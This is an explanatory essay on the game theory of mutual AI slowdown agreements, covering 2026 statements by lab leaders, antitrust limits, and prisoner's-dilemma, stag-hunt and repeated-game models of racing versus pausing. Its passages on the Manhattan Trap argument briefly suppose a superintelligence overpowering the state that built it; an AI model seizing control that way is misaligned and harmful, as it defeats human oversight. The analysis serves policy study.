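# Defection incentives and the stability of mutual AI slowdown agreements

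## What a mutual slowdown agreement is and why it must enforce itself

A mutual AI slowdown agreement is a proposed deal in which rival companies or states each limit their development of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) on condition that the others do the same. Supporters mostly want more time for safety research, security work and legislatures to catch up. The obstacle is that a party that holds back while its rivals carry on may lose its market or military position and gain little safety in return, since a rival can still build the dangerous system.

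Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, shared a stage in Davos on 20 January 2026, according to Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026). In the World Economic Forum's transcript, Hassabis suggests that a slightly slower pace might be good because it would help society get the change right, but adds that it "would require some coordination". Amodei thought AI might surpass people at everything within a year or two, and said he wished he had Hassabis's timeline of five to ten years instead. When the moderator told him he could just slow down, Amodei replied that he could not, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" with them. He said that if the United States stopped selling chips to China, the contest would be between his company and Hassabis's,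 and he was very confident the two of them could work that out.

On another panel that week, someone asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined. He said "I think so," according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*.

### What the labs offered in 2026

Racing means developing AI at full speed, pacing means developing it at a deliberately limited speed, and pausing means no longer advancing its capabilities. Most of what the labs proposed in 2026 was about pacing.

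Anthropic came closest to offering a pause. In June it wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). That condition is demanding, since Anthropic had in mind several well-resourced labs, in more than one country, stopping on the same terms and checking on one another.

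On 28 July some 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, and wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), a policy specialist who had talked to signatories said that many wanted only the option to slow down. Some signatories had doubts even about having that option. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes a Google employee who thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but who signed because they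 thought it was better to have a plan than to react in a panic.

The heads of the labs went further on 12 September. That morning, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed three steps. Anthropic committed on its own to the first, giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The second, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, depends on the other companies and in part on government help. The third depends on authoritarian governments. Within nine hours, Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Hassabis had endorsed the essay in short social media posts, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Musk wrote only "Dario is right", and Hassabis wrote that the details still needed working through. Altman also promised that OpenAI would take in evaluators, according to ABC News'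 *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable, but argued for legal speed limits. By the end of November, Anthropic had also taken some small steps to slow down without requiring other labs to do the same. It would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and it delayed its next model's pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to make everyone wait 60 to 90 days, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. The difference between the two waiting periods is about as close as any lab has come to measuring how much its restraint depends on that of others. The same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards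 in place before each step up (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

### Firms under law, states without it

The distinction in Amodei's Davos remark matters because companies in one country have a government that can compel them. Nolan reports that in the summer of 2026 Anthropic suspended two models entirely for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of another model after officials examined what it could do. Those episodes concerned access to models rather than their development, but they leave little doubt that Washington can stop an American lab when it wants to. If Congress required every developer to halt at some threshold of capability, labs would need to trust the regulator rather than each other.

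Without such a statute, a joint pause could violate antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they condemn some kinds outright, and a pact to limit output is the textbook case. A joint pause is, in form, a promise among competitors not to develop or release products. Felstead analyzes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities triggers a pause, first by its own developer and then by others with similar models. If each lab decides for itself, under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but nothing binds the labs to pause. If the labs sign a formal pact, the commitments, notifications, checks and penalties that would make it work would also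 be evidence of an unlawful agreement. A version in which each lab contracts separately with a common auditor falls somewhere in between.

Arguing that the pact is needed for safety might not protect it either. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding endangered the public. Felstead thinks judges might also be reluctant to accept that competition in AI is too dangerous, though he says they could be more receptive when the risks are catastrophic. A company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation and triple damages. A private pact between American labs therefore cannot currently rely on the courts. Like a treaty, it would depend on the parties' own interest in keeping it, though Congress could change this with one law.

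Nobody can pass a law that binds both the United States and China. They can sign a treaty, but no international court or police force can make a great power shut down a training run. A deal between them therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers keeping it to breaking it, given how the others would respond, such as by resuming their own development. Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, concluded from that January's Davos meeting that an agreement based on trusting the United States looked out of reach. A self-enforcing agreement doesn't require that trust, because rivals who distrust each other can still keep a bargain if breaking it would leave them worse off. But it is more demanding than trust in another way, because goodwill will not hold it together once a party would gain by breaking it.

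The two settings are also connected because, as Amodei concedes, democracies can pace themselves only as far as American companies' lead over China's allows. Beyond that point, unrestrained projects pull ahead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this limit is severe, since he believes that making the risk very small takes many years of slowdown and that the US lead is much shorter. He therefore favours an international deal such as Plan A, a proposal from his group, the AI Futures Project. If he is right, even a perfect domestic statute would leave most of the problem unsolved. If a year or two is enough to greatly reduce the risk, as Amodei's September essay suggests it might be, domestic pacing can achieve more.

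### The game in its smallest form

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose, and its simplest model is enough to define "self-enforcing" precisely. The model has two players, A and B, which may be companies or states. Each can either pause, meaning it keeps to whatever limit the agreement sets, or race. A payoff is a number that ranks an outcome for a player, taking into account everything that player cares about, including profit, security and the chance of a catastrophe. Each cell of the table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

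| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | R, R | S, T |
| A races | T, S | P, P |

The letters conventionally stand for the temptation to race while the rival pauses (T), the reward for pausing together (R), the punishment of racing together (P) and the sucker's payoff for pausing alone (S). Using the same letters for both players is a simplification, because a company that is far ahead will value a freeze differently from one that is far behind.

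A set of choices is an equilibrium if no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Suppose both players pause. A receives R, but would receive T if it alone switched to racing. Mutual pausing is therefore an equilibrium only if R is at least as large as T for both players. If both race, a player that pauses alone receives S instead of P, so mutual racing is an equilibrium whenever P is at least as large as S.

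Two sides that can each pause or race are in a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S, where T is the payoff for racing while the rival pauses, R for both pausing, P for both racing, and S for pausing while the rival races. With T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, racing is better whatever the rival does, yielding 4 rather than 3 if the rival pauses and 2 rather than 1 if it races. Both sides therefore race and get 2, although both could have had 3. If the two highest payoffs are swapped, so that R = 4 and T = 3, the game becomes a stag hunt. Pausing is then the best response to a rival that pauses, while racing is still the best response to a rival that races. This game has two equilibria, both pausing and both racing, and which one the players reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

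Commentators in 2026 almost always described the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Transformer did so in January, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the term to the July statement, and Martin used it in September in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. The label goes beyond what the executives had said. Their remarks imply that they would rather all slow down than all race (R > P) and would rather race than slow down alone (P > S), which is true in a stag hunt as well as a prisoner's dilemma. The games differ in whether a lab would race if it knew that its rivals had really stopped. In a prisoner's dilemma it would (T > R), but Anthropic's June pledge, read literally, puts R above T. Martin's own account is that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other would not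 take advantage. That sounds more like a stag hunt, because such an assurance is useless in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, where a player who knows that the other will hold back does best by racing.

A lab that would gain much more from defecting while others comply (T) than from mutual compliance (R) would also have good reason to make the same pledge, so estimates of these payoffs have to rest on evidence other than press statements. Felstead takes the case for a pause seriously but still sees huge incentives to defect.

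### Defection and withdrawal

To defect is to advance AI beyond what the agreement allows. The table has one row for this, but a party can defect openly or secretly. Under a treaty that caps the size of training runs, a state defects openly if it starts an oversized run without hiding it. Its rivals can respond the same day, so it gains at most a head start. A state that trains the same model in an undeclared data centre defects secretly, and it receives T until the defection is discovered. The detection delay is the time between the start of a defection and its discovery. A breakout is a defection, open or secret, meant to gain a lead before the others can respond.

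Withdrawal means leaving the agreement openly, with or without the required notice. A state that gives notice and waits until the notice period ends before starting a large training run has broken no promise. The other states still lose the benefit of its restraint, but they have been warned.

Anthropic worried most about secret defection, and wanted systems that would keep a bad actor from using a coordinated slowdown to "jump ahead in secret". Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* quotes that phrase with some sarcasm about the whole exercise. Anthropic also pointed out that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Without those terms, two parties may honestly disagree about whether a training run is a defection, and one may retaliate against an act that the other thought was allowed.

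### What stability turns on

The distance between T and R is the money and power that a defector stands to gain. Martin notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing in September to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that AI stocks fell in the week after their leaders called for restraint. States stand to gain a strategic advantage. Amodei argues that the distance is smaller than it looks if the agreement is a speed limit and not a halt, because a country gives up relatively little advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", in the words that ABC News quotes. That may be true for a country whose rival is slowing at the same rate, but it is weaker evidence about how much a country could gain by cheating on the limit.

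It also matters whether anyone would detect a violation. A letter of 4 September from the New York State Assembly (2026) called on the labs to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could independently verify, and Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any pacing commitment. Evaluators with desks and company laptops can learn a lot about a firm that has invited them in, but a government running a secret project will not invite them.

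Detecting a defection helps only if the other parties still have time to respond. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has found that the length of software tasks AI can complete on its own doubles roughly every four months, as Felstead reports. At that rate, a project that went unnoticed for a year while everyone else stood still would be three doublings ahead, able to handle tasks eight times as long. Amodei compares an AI speed limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers and left each side its deterrent. A country with a thousand missiles could still deter one that had secretly built two hundred more. It is much less clear that a country three doublings behind in AI would keep a comparable deterrent.

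The terms also favour some parties over others. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Amodei, who proposes slowing the race, runs the company that is winning it. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to pace themselves without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their appeal was a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that favour the firms they are supposed to restrain. Neither point shows that Amodei is insincere. But he writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead, and a reader in Beijing or at a smaller lab could take that as a reason to refuse an agreement.

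Some parties may also never sign. Berkowitz says that nobody in China was having the same kind of moment as the American executives in September. Later that month, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence urged the whole industry to take steps like Amodei's evaluators, but an American accord does not bind Chinese labs. Axios also points to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These models were closing the gap with the leading labs, and once a developer has released one, neither the developer nor any government can recall the copies.

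## When racing pays and when pausing pays

The usual case against a slowdown agreement is that if one side slows, its rival will press ahead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) attributes versions of this argument to the investor Marc Andreessen, the economist Tyler Cowen and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (Papenhausen, 2026), an August post on the forum LessWrong, quotes two of the fuller versions and responds to them. In 2024, Aschenbrenner called hopes of a safety treaty fanciful. He argued that governments alarmed enough to want one would also see that being a few months behind could leave them behind permanently, so the incentive to break out of it would be too great. In 2026, Hunter Ash argued on social media that nuclear deterrence has no counterpart in AI. A country can keep a nuclear bomb for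 retaliation, but if building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act, a country that kept its promise would have no way to retaliate against one that cheated.

Others simply call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios did in July. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark built from game-theory scenarios, uses capability races as its example of a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as its example of a stag hunt.

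The situation is a prisoner's dilemma only if a side would still race against a rival that had stopped, because it prefers racing alone (T) to mutual restraint (R). Aschenbrenner claims that a side would. Ash's point about retaliation doesn't establish this, because it concerns only how bad it is to hold back alone.

The fact that everyone is racing doesn't show which game they are in either, since mutual racing is an equilibrium in both. Katja Grace, who questioned the arms-race analogy in Time in 2023, has pressed this point for years. In Grace (2026), *AI as a Trojan horse race*, she imagines cities hauling wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. The cities are racing, but it may not be in their interest. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that racing at all costs seems absurd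 once one understands the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Testing his claim requires including both the prize and the danger in the payoffs.

### RAND's one-shot race

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for RAND, an American research organisation, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model a race between two countries. The prisoner's dilemma in the title is only half of what they found. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Each country chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to accelerate, which means giving less priority to reducing risk. The model assumes that exactly one of them will develop it first.

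The winner receives A, and the loser receives B, the benefit of using the technology after someone else has developed it. If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the cautious country wins with probability x, which is less than one half. If one or both accelerate, both suffer harm c, which represents misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

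Abraham and colleagues don't assign numerical values to these quantities. Suppose that A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, and that the baseline pace is the cooperative choice.

| Payoff | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| T (accelerate alone) | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 76 − c |
| R (both keep to the baseline) | 0.5A + 0.5B | 60 |
| P (both accelerate) | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 60 − c |
| S (keep to the baseline alone) | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 44 − c |

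Accelerating alone beats mutual restraint when T > R, which simplifies to (0.5 − x)(A − B) > c. The left side is the extra expected prize from accelerating while the rival does not, which is 0.2 × 80 = 16 in the example. If c is 10, T is 66 and R is 60, so each country accelerates whatever the other does, and both end up with 50. If c is 30, T falls to 46 and the game becomes a stag hunt, in which a country that trusts its rival to hold back does better by holding back too.

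The threshold of 16 depends heavily on the inputs. If cutting corners barely improves a country's odds, so that x is 0.45, the threshold falls to 4. It also falls to 4 if the loser can share in most of the benefits, so that B is 80. If the cautious country almost always loses, so that x is 0.1, the threshold rises to 32. So people who agree about how dangerous AGI is can still disagree about which game they are in, because they disagree about how much cutting corners improves the odds of winning or how much worse off the loser is.

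The term c is only the additional danger from going faster. Someone who expects AGI to be about as dangerous whether it is developed slowly or quickly should set c near zero, however worried they are, and the game is then a prisoner's dilemma. The case for pacing therefore depends on whether people would use the extra time to make the technology safer.

One thing never changes in this model. P exceeds S by 16 at every value of c, because once the rival accelerates, the shared cost arrives whatever the other country does. It can only give up its even chance of the prize. That is why even a very large c does not make restraint safe for a country that expects its rival to cheat. (RAND's repeated version of the game adds the returns that countries collect along the way, which can make restraint easier or harder to sustain.)

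### How likely doom has to be

Papenhausen models a starker choice, between building superintelligence and not building it. If the winner's AI does what its makers want, the winner receives W and the loser receives −W, assuming that whatever the winner gains is taken from the loser. With probability q, whoever builds it first loses control of the AI, and both sides receive D, the large negative value of doom. If neither builds, both receive 0. If both build, each has an even chance of being first.

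A side that builds alone therefore gets W with probability 1 − q and D with probability q. Writing |D| for the size of the loss, T = (1 − q)W − q|D|. Since R = 0, racing alone is worse than mutual restraint as soon as T is negative, that is, when

q > W / (W + |D|).

The crossover comes at a 10% chance of doom if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Ash's figure, a chance of doom "well north of 50%", is roughly what the formula gives if doom is only about as bad as winning is good. That is a strange assumption, because doom would mean the loss of everyone's future.

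The formula doesn't include how bad losing would be or the odds of winning a two-sided race, because a side deciding whether to race against a rival that has stopped cannot lose to that rival. So Ash's fear of a rival's victory, even if well founded, cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

Judging by the two models, speed limits may be easier to keep than a halt, provided that they remove a comparable share of the danger. In RAND's example, a country that is alone in keeping to the baseline still has a 30% chance of winning, and the temptation to accelerate is a fifth of the gap between winning and losing. In Papenhausen's model, a party that abstains gives up the prize, and the temptation before counting doom is half of that gap. Whether speed limits would remove as much of the danger as a halt is an engineering question outside the scope of both models.

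### How sure a side must be of its rival

Papenhausen concludes that an agreement not to build superintelligence is feasible, in the game-theoretic sense, whenever the game is a stag hunt. Strictly speaking, the agreement would then need only verification and assurance, not enforcement. This is correct, but the amount of assurance needed varies enormously, and near the crossover each side must be almost certain that the other will comply.

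Let p be the probability that the rival pauses. Pausing yields pR + (1 − p)S on average, and racing yields pT + (1 − p)P. In a stag hunt, pausing is therefore the better choice only if p is at least

(P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T)).

The numerator is what a side loses by pausing when its rival races, and R − T is what it gains by pausing when its rival pauses too. The figures below are an illustration based on Papenhausen's model, with W = 1, losing = −1 and D = −9. They are not results from the post.

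| Chance of doom (q) | T | R | P | S | How likely the rival must be to pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.50 | 0 | −0.45 | −1.40 | Pausing never pays |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | −0.90 | −1.80 | 100% |
| 12% | −0.20 | 0 | −1.08 | −1.96 | 81% |
| 20% | −1.00 | 0 | −1.80 | −2.60 | 44% |

When the chance of doom is 12%, the game is already a stag hunt, but a side that thinks its rival is 75% likely to comply should still race. Pausing gains it only 0.20 if the rival also pauses and loses it 0.88 if the rival races. At a 20% chance of doom, the same side should pause. If the rival is as likely to cheat as to comply, pausing is the better choice only once the chance of doom passes about 18%.

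Papenhausen argues that lab heads' own beliefs should make cooperation with China possible, and notes that Amodei and Musk have both put the risk of doom at 10% or more. But at a ratio of nine to one, a leader who puts the risk at 10% should pause only if certain that the rival will too. At 99 to one, the same leader should pause even if the rival is only 9% likely to do so. The argument therefore needs doom to be far worse than nine to one, and nobody has measured this ratio.

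A greater fear of losing leaves the crossover at 10% but raises the confidence needed. If losing to a rival is as bad as doom, and so worth −9 instead of −1, the confidence needed rises from 81% to 96% at a 12% risk, and from 44% to 80% at a 20% risk. Ash's argument is a decent argument that a frightened government would want very good inspections before joining an agreement, but it does not show that no stable agreement exists.

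The same is true of RAND's numbers. With a threshold of 16, the confidence needed is 16 divided by the shared cost, c, which gives 80% when c is 20 and 50% when c is 32. A more elaborate model, *Racing to Ruin*, has the same pair of outcomes. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 468* that at intermediate levels of trust, both stopping at once and racing until disaster are equilibria.

All of this depends on the assumption that a second racer adds no danger. In RAND's model, one accelerating country is enough to cause the full shared harm, c, and in Papenhausen's, only the first AI to arrive can cause doom. Abraham and colleagues list the assumption among their model's limitations, and Papenhausen, replying to a comment, grants that dropping it could make mutual pausing the only equilibrium. If two accelerating countries caused twice the shared harm of one, P in the RAND example would be 60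 − 2c, and any c above 16 would make restraint the best choice whatever the rival did. The game would no longer be a stag hunt, and trust would no longer matter. In Papenhausen's model, if each racing project had its own independent chance q of dooming everyone, pausing would likewise be the best choice whatever the rival did once q exceeded about 11%.

Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on how AI would go wrong. If the first superintelligence can block every later one, a second project adds little risk. If several uncontrolled systems could each do irreparable harm, a state that joins a race makes its own destruction more likely, so a rival's racing is a poor reason to join. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms and assume that the danger grows as the more advanced one gets further ahead of safety research. They too find that racing is the only equilibrium when the hazard is low,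 pacing is the only one when it is high, and either can be an equilibrium in between.

### Whether a race defeats itself

So far, q and D could take any value. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that people who want the United States to race cannot consistently assume small values for them. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage, even over nuclear powers. It also assumes that states understand this, act rationally and care above all about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts both assumptions should fear the race, but they don't defend either assumption, and others doubt that the advantage would be decisive.

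Their first reason against racing is the risk of war. If an American project would soon make China's nuclear deterrent useless, China has reason to attack the data centres and chip plants before the project is finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited strike. The US could avoid that danger if China had not grasped what was at stake, but then there would be no Chinese project to beat. The US could try to hide its own project, but enormous data centres are hard to hide. China might also hold off because it thought it could win, but then the race would be close and the US would not have the lead that was supposed to leave time for safety work. Better secrecy doesn't help much, because a rival that cannot steal the research has more reason to bomb the project.

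The same premise implies a risk of losing control, because a machine able to overpower a great power's armed forces could also overpower the state that built it. Katzke and Futerman add that a decisive lead would probably require capabilities to jump abruptly, since slow progress would give rivals time to catch up or intervene. An abrupt jump would also leave researchers the least time to work out how to control the system. Even if they succeeded, the few people in charge of the AI would hold the same advantage over their own country as over its enemies, so the United States might lose its democracy even if it won the race.

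Katzke and Futerman conclude from this that the race is a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. Their example gives each side 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. (Their table swaps the 2 and the 0, which contradicts their text.) With these values, a state should hold back if its rival is at least 11% likely to do the same, so they think verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

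Another example in the same paper favors racing instead. In it, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it refrains, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, and it regards Chinese dominance as just as bad as extinction. Katzke and Futerman accept that a state concerned only with survival would go ahead, since 10% is the smaller risk. An agreement would reverse that decision only if it made the United States more than 90% confident that China would not build superintelligence.

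The required confidence is 11% in one example and over 90% in the other because the second leaves out war and the concentration of power at home, and assumes the United States is certain to get there first. So the argument can rest on loss of control alone only if that risk is large. Otherwise it must also include the other dangers, and those must threaten a side that races alone. Katzke and Futerman write that the critical probability falls as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens. But that gap is R − P, so proving that a two-sided race would be a disaster doesn't show that R exceeds T. If R doesn't exceed T, a state would still break out against a rival that had stopped.

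The danger of war applies even to a lone racer, since a single project is enough to provoke an attack, and this is the strongest part of the argument. The danger of losing control applies less, because a state whose rival has really stopped can take more time over safety. And the officials who would control the AI may not see their own power as a danger. The argument is therefore strong against someone like Aschenbrenner, who expects AI to give a decisive advantage and expects rivals to understand this. It is weaker against a leader who thinks the AI will be controllable and that Beijing would protest but not attack.

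### Leaders who weigh the risks differently

In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that there could be no moratorium without losing the competitive edge to China, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that it was important to stay ahead of China, according to Reuters reports cited in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026). It is unclear from these remarks which payoffs motivate them. Johnson may think doom very unlikely, value winning very highly, or believe that China would cheat. Only the last is a problem that inspectors could solve.

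A leader can discount doom by thinking it improbable or by caring less about what happens after leaving office. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a party fighting a presidential election every four years may make choices that go against the country's long-term interest. In Papenhausen's model, a politician who halves the weight of doom from 9 to 4.5 raises the crossover from 10% to 18%, and would therefore race against a rival that had stopped even if convinced that the risk was 15%.

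Winning may also be worth more than the examples assume. If W is 3 instead of 1 and doom stays at −9, the crossover rises to 25%. One reader of Papenhausen's post suggested that a person in power might see a fast route to superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less indefinitely. Papenhausen doubted that government officials think this way, but said that lab chiefs very well might. If each side would gain more by winning the race than it would lose by losing it, both prefer a race to a mutual pause when the risk of doom is very low, so they have no dilemma and no reason to negotiate.

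These replies change the numbers but not the logic, and evidence could in principle settle some of them. Disagreement between the two sides is a harder problem. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards, and say that differing perceptions would change the strategies. Suppose, with W = 1 and D = −9 again, that one government puts the chance of doom at 20% and the other at 5%. The less worried government gets 0.50 by racing alone and 0 by pausing, so it races. The more worried one, seeing this, compares −1.80 for racing with −2.60 for holding back, and races as well. Perfect inspections would only confirm to the more worried government that its rival is racing. Evidence that changes the less worried government's mind could help, as could penalties or side payments that change its payoffs.

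Even the suspicion of such a difference can undermine a pause. If a government thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival's leaders are the unworried kind, it can be at most 70% confident that they will pause. That is enough for the government to pause too if the risk of doom is 20%, which requires 44% confidence, but not if the risk is 12%, which requires 81%.

American expressions of alarm may not give Beijing much confidence either. The Chinese experts in Qi's article, which appeared in the state-run *Global Times*, saw no real conflict between Americans who want to slow down and those who refuse to stop, saying that both want to contain China and preserve American technological dominance. Someone who reads Amodei's proposals that way will not conclude from them that Washington fears the technology enough to restrain itself. This is why Abraham and colleagues ask for more than a shared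 fear of catastrophe. They want the risks to be common knowledge, so that each government knows that the other sees them and that its own fear is visible to the other.

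## Restraint between rivals who can see each other's moves

In the models above, each side chooses only once. Labs and governments would keep choosing month after month, and if each can see what the other did last month, it can make its own restraint depend on that. This matters most in a prisoner's dilemma, where a single round between self-interested players always ends in a race.

Suppose both sides follow a rule that game theorists call grim trigger: pause for as long as everyone has paused, and race forever after any defection. A side that keeps to the rule receives R in every round. A side that defects receives T once and P in every round after that. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a side puts on the next round compared with this one. Impatience lowers it, and so does any chance that there will be no next round. Pausing forever is then worth R/(1 − δ) and defecting is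 worth T + δP/(1 − δ), so pausing is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses illustrative payoffs of T = 3.2, R = 2.5, P = 1.0 and S = 0.6 for two countries that face a 10% chance of catastrophe if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. With these payoffs, the pause holds if each country's discount factor is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 0.32. A defector gains 0.7 once and then loses 1.5 in every later round, so only a very impatient country gains overall by defecting. Even a government that saw a 50% chance of being in office next round, and cared about nothing after it left, would keep the pause.

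Grim trigger is one case of a broader result, the folk theorem. If the game has no known end and the players put enough weight on the future, any feasible pattern of play that gives each player more than it could secure alone can be an equilibrium. But permanent racing is also an equilibrium, and the theorem gives no reason to expect a better one.

Racing forever is also an odd threat, since it hurts the side that carries it out, and both sides would gain by forgiving a defection. But the punishment can be as short as one round. If both sides race for that round and then go back to pausing, the weight needed with Gan's payoffs rises only to 0.47.

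### A known last round

Restraint fails if both sides know when the game will end. Suppose they know there will be exactly ten rounds. In the tenth, there is no future cooperation to protect, so both race. In the ninth, nothing either side does can change what happens in the tenth, so both race then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Swistak (2025) writes in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that a game whose length is common knowledge has a single, inefficient equilibrium, just like the one-shot game.

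This argument applies to a pause with a fixed expiry date only if the parties' behavior during the pause doesn't affect what happens afterward. If a party that cheated would get worse terms in the next treaty, the last year of the old one isn't the final round. The argument also applies only if the final round is a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, mutual restraint is an equilibrium even in the final round, so cooperation need not unravel.

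### When AGI can arrive in any round

The more troubling last round is the arrival of AGI, whose date nobody knows. Abraham and colleagues model this uncertainty with a repeated version of their race. In each round, AGI does not arrive with probability p (unrelated here to trust in the rival), and the countries collect an interim return on their progress so far. AGI arrives with probability 1 − p, in which case the countries receive the payoffs of the one-shot game and the game ends.

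In the simplest version, each country picks one pace and sticks to it until AGI arrives. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium if

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < the per-round gain from restraint.

The second bracket is the one-shot temptation, which is the extra expected prize from accelerating alone minus the shared harm. The gain on the right is a country's interim return when both hold back minus its interim return when it accelerates alone. In the earlier example, the extra prize was 16, so a shared harm of 10 leaves a temptation of 6. If p is 0.9, the countries can expect nine rounds without AGI before it arrives, so the gain has to be only 6/9, or about 0.67, per round. If p is 0.5, they can expect one such round, so the gain has to be 6.

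That gain has no obvious source. A country that accelerates alone would normally have better products to sell in the meantime, which makes the gain negative. No value of p can then satisfy the condition while the temptation is positive. Haste might cause accidents and a public backlash, but that possibility is a weak basis for a treaty.

In this version, however, the game repeats but neither country can react to the other. Abraham and colleagues also work out a grim-trigger version, in which both countries accelerate permanently once either has done so, and it is much more favourable to restraint. If interim returns are the same whatever the countries do, restraint holds when c exceeds (1 − p) × 16. With c at 10, it holds easily when p is 0.9 (10 against 1.6) and narrowly when p is 0.5 (10 against 8), although the one-shot game with the same numbers is a prisoner's dilemma. A country that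 cheats benefits from better odds only if AGI arrives during its one-round head start, but the harm comes whenever AGI arrives, because both countries are accelerating after that round. If accelerating alone also earns 5 more per round than any other outcome, restraint still holds when p is 0.9 (10 against 6.1) but fails when p is 0.5 (10 against 10.5).

So p matters a lot, and it depends partly on the length of a round, which in practice is the time a rival takes to notice and respond. If AGI has an even chance of arriving within a year, p is 0.5 for a rival that reacts once a year and 0.84 for one that reacts every quarter.

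Two simplifications limit this result. In the model, p, the chance of arrival, is the same at either pace, so a mutual slowdown makes AGI less dangerous without delaying it. The model also holds p constant over time. If p instead rises as the technology gets closer, a pact that holds comfortably early on may fail later, and parties who foresee this have less reason to keep it now.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

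Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two profit-maximizing firms without dividing time into rounds. Each firm can change speed at any moment and immediately sees what the other is doing.

Each firm picks a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past development. Safety research raises a safety threshold at a constant speed g, which is less than 1, so a firm that keeps racing eventually passes it. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face the same hazard rate, which is the chance of a disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. This rate stays the same or rises as the more capable firm moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. If a firm is already above the threshold, pausing doesn't remove the danger until the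 threshold catches up.

A firm's own development raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's development lowers them at a smaller rate, β. When both firms race, each firm's profits therefore grow at α − β. When they pace, moving together along the threshold at speed g, profits grow at g(α − β). Pacing thus slows profit growth by (1 − g)(α − β) but avoids the hazard. Since the hazard can rise during a race, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would give a race starting at the threshold the same value as the actual hazard does. Both firms do better by pacing than by racing when the effective hazard exceeds (1 − g)(α − β).

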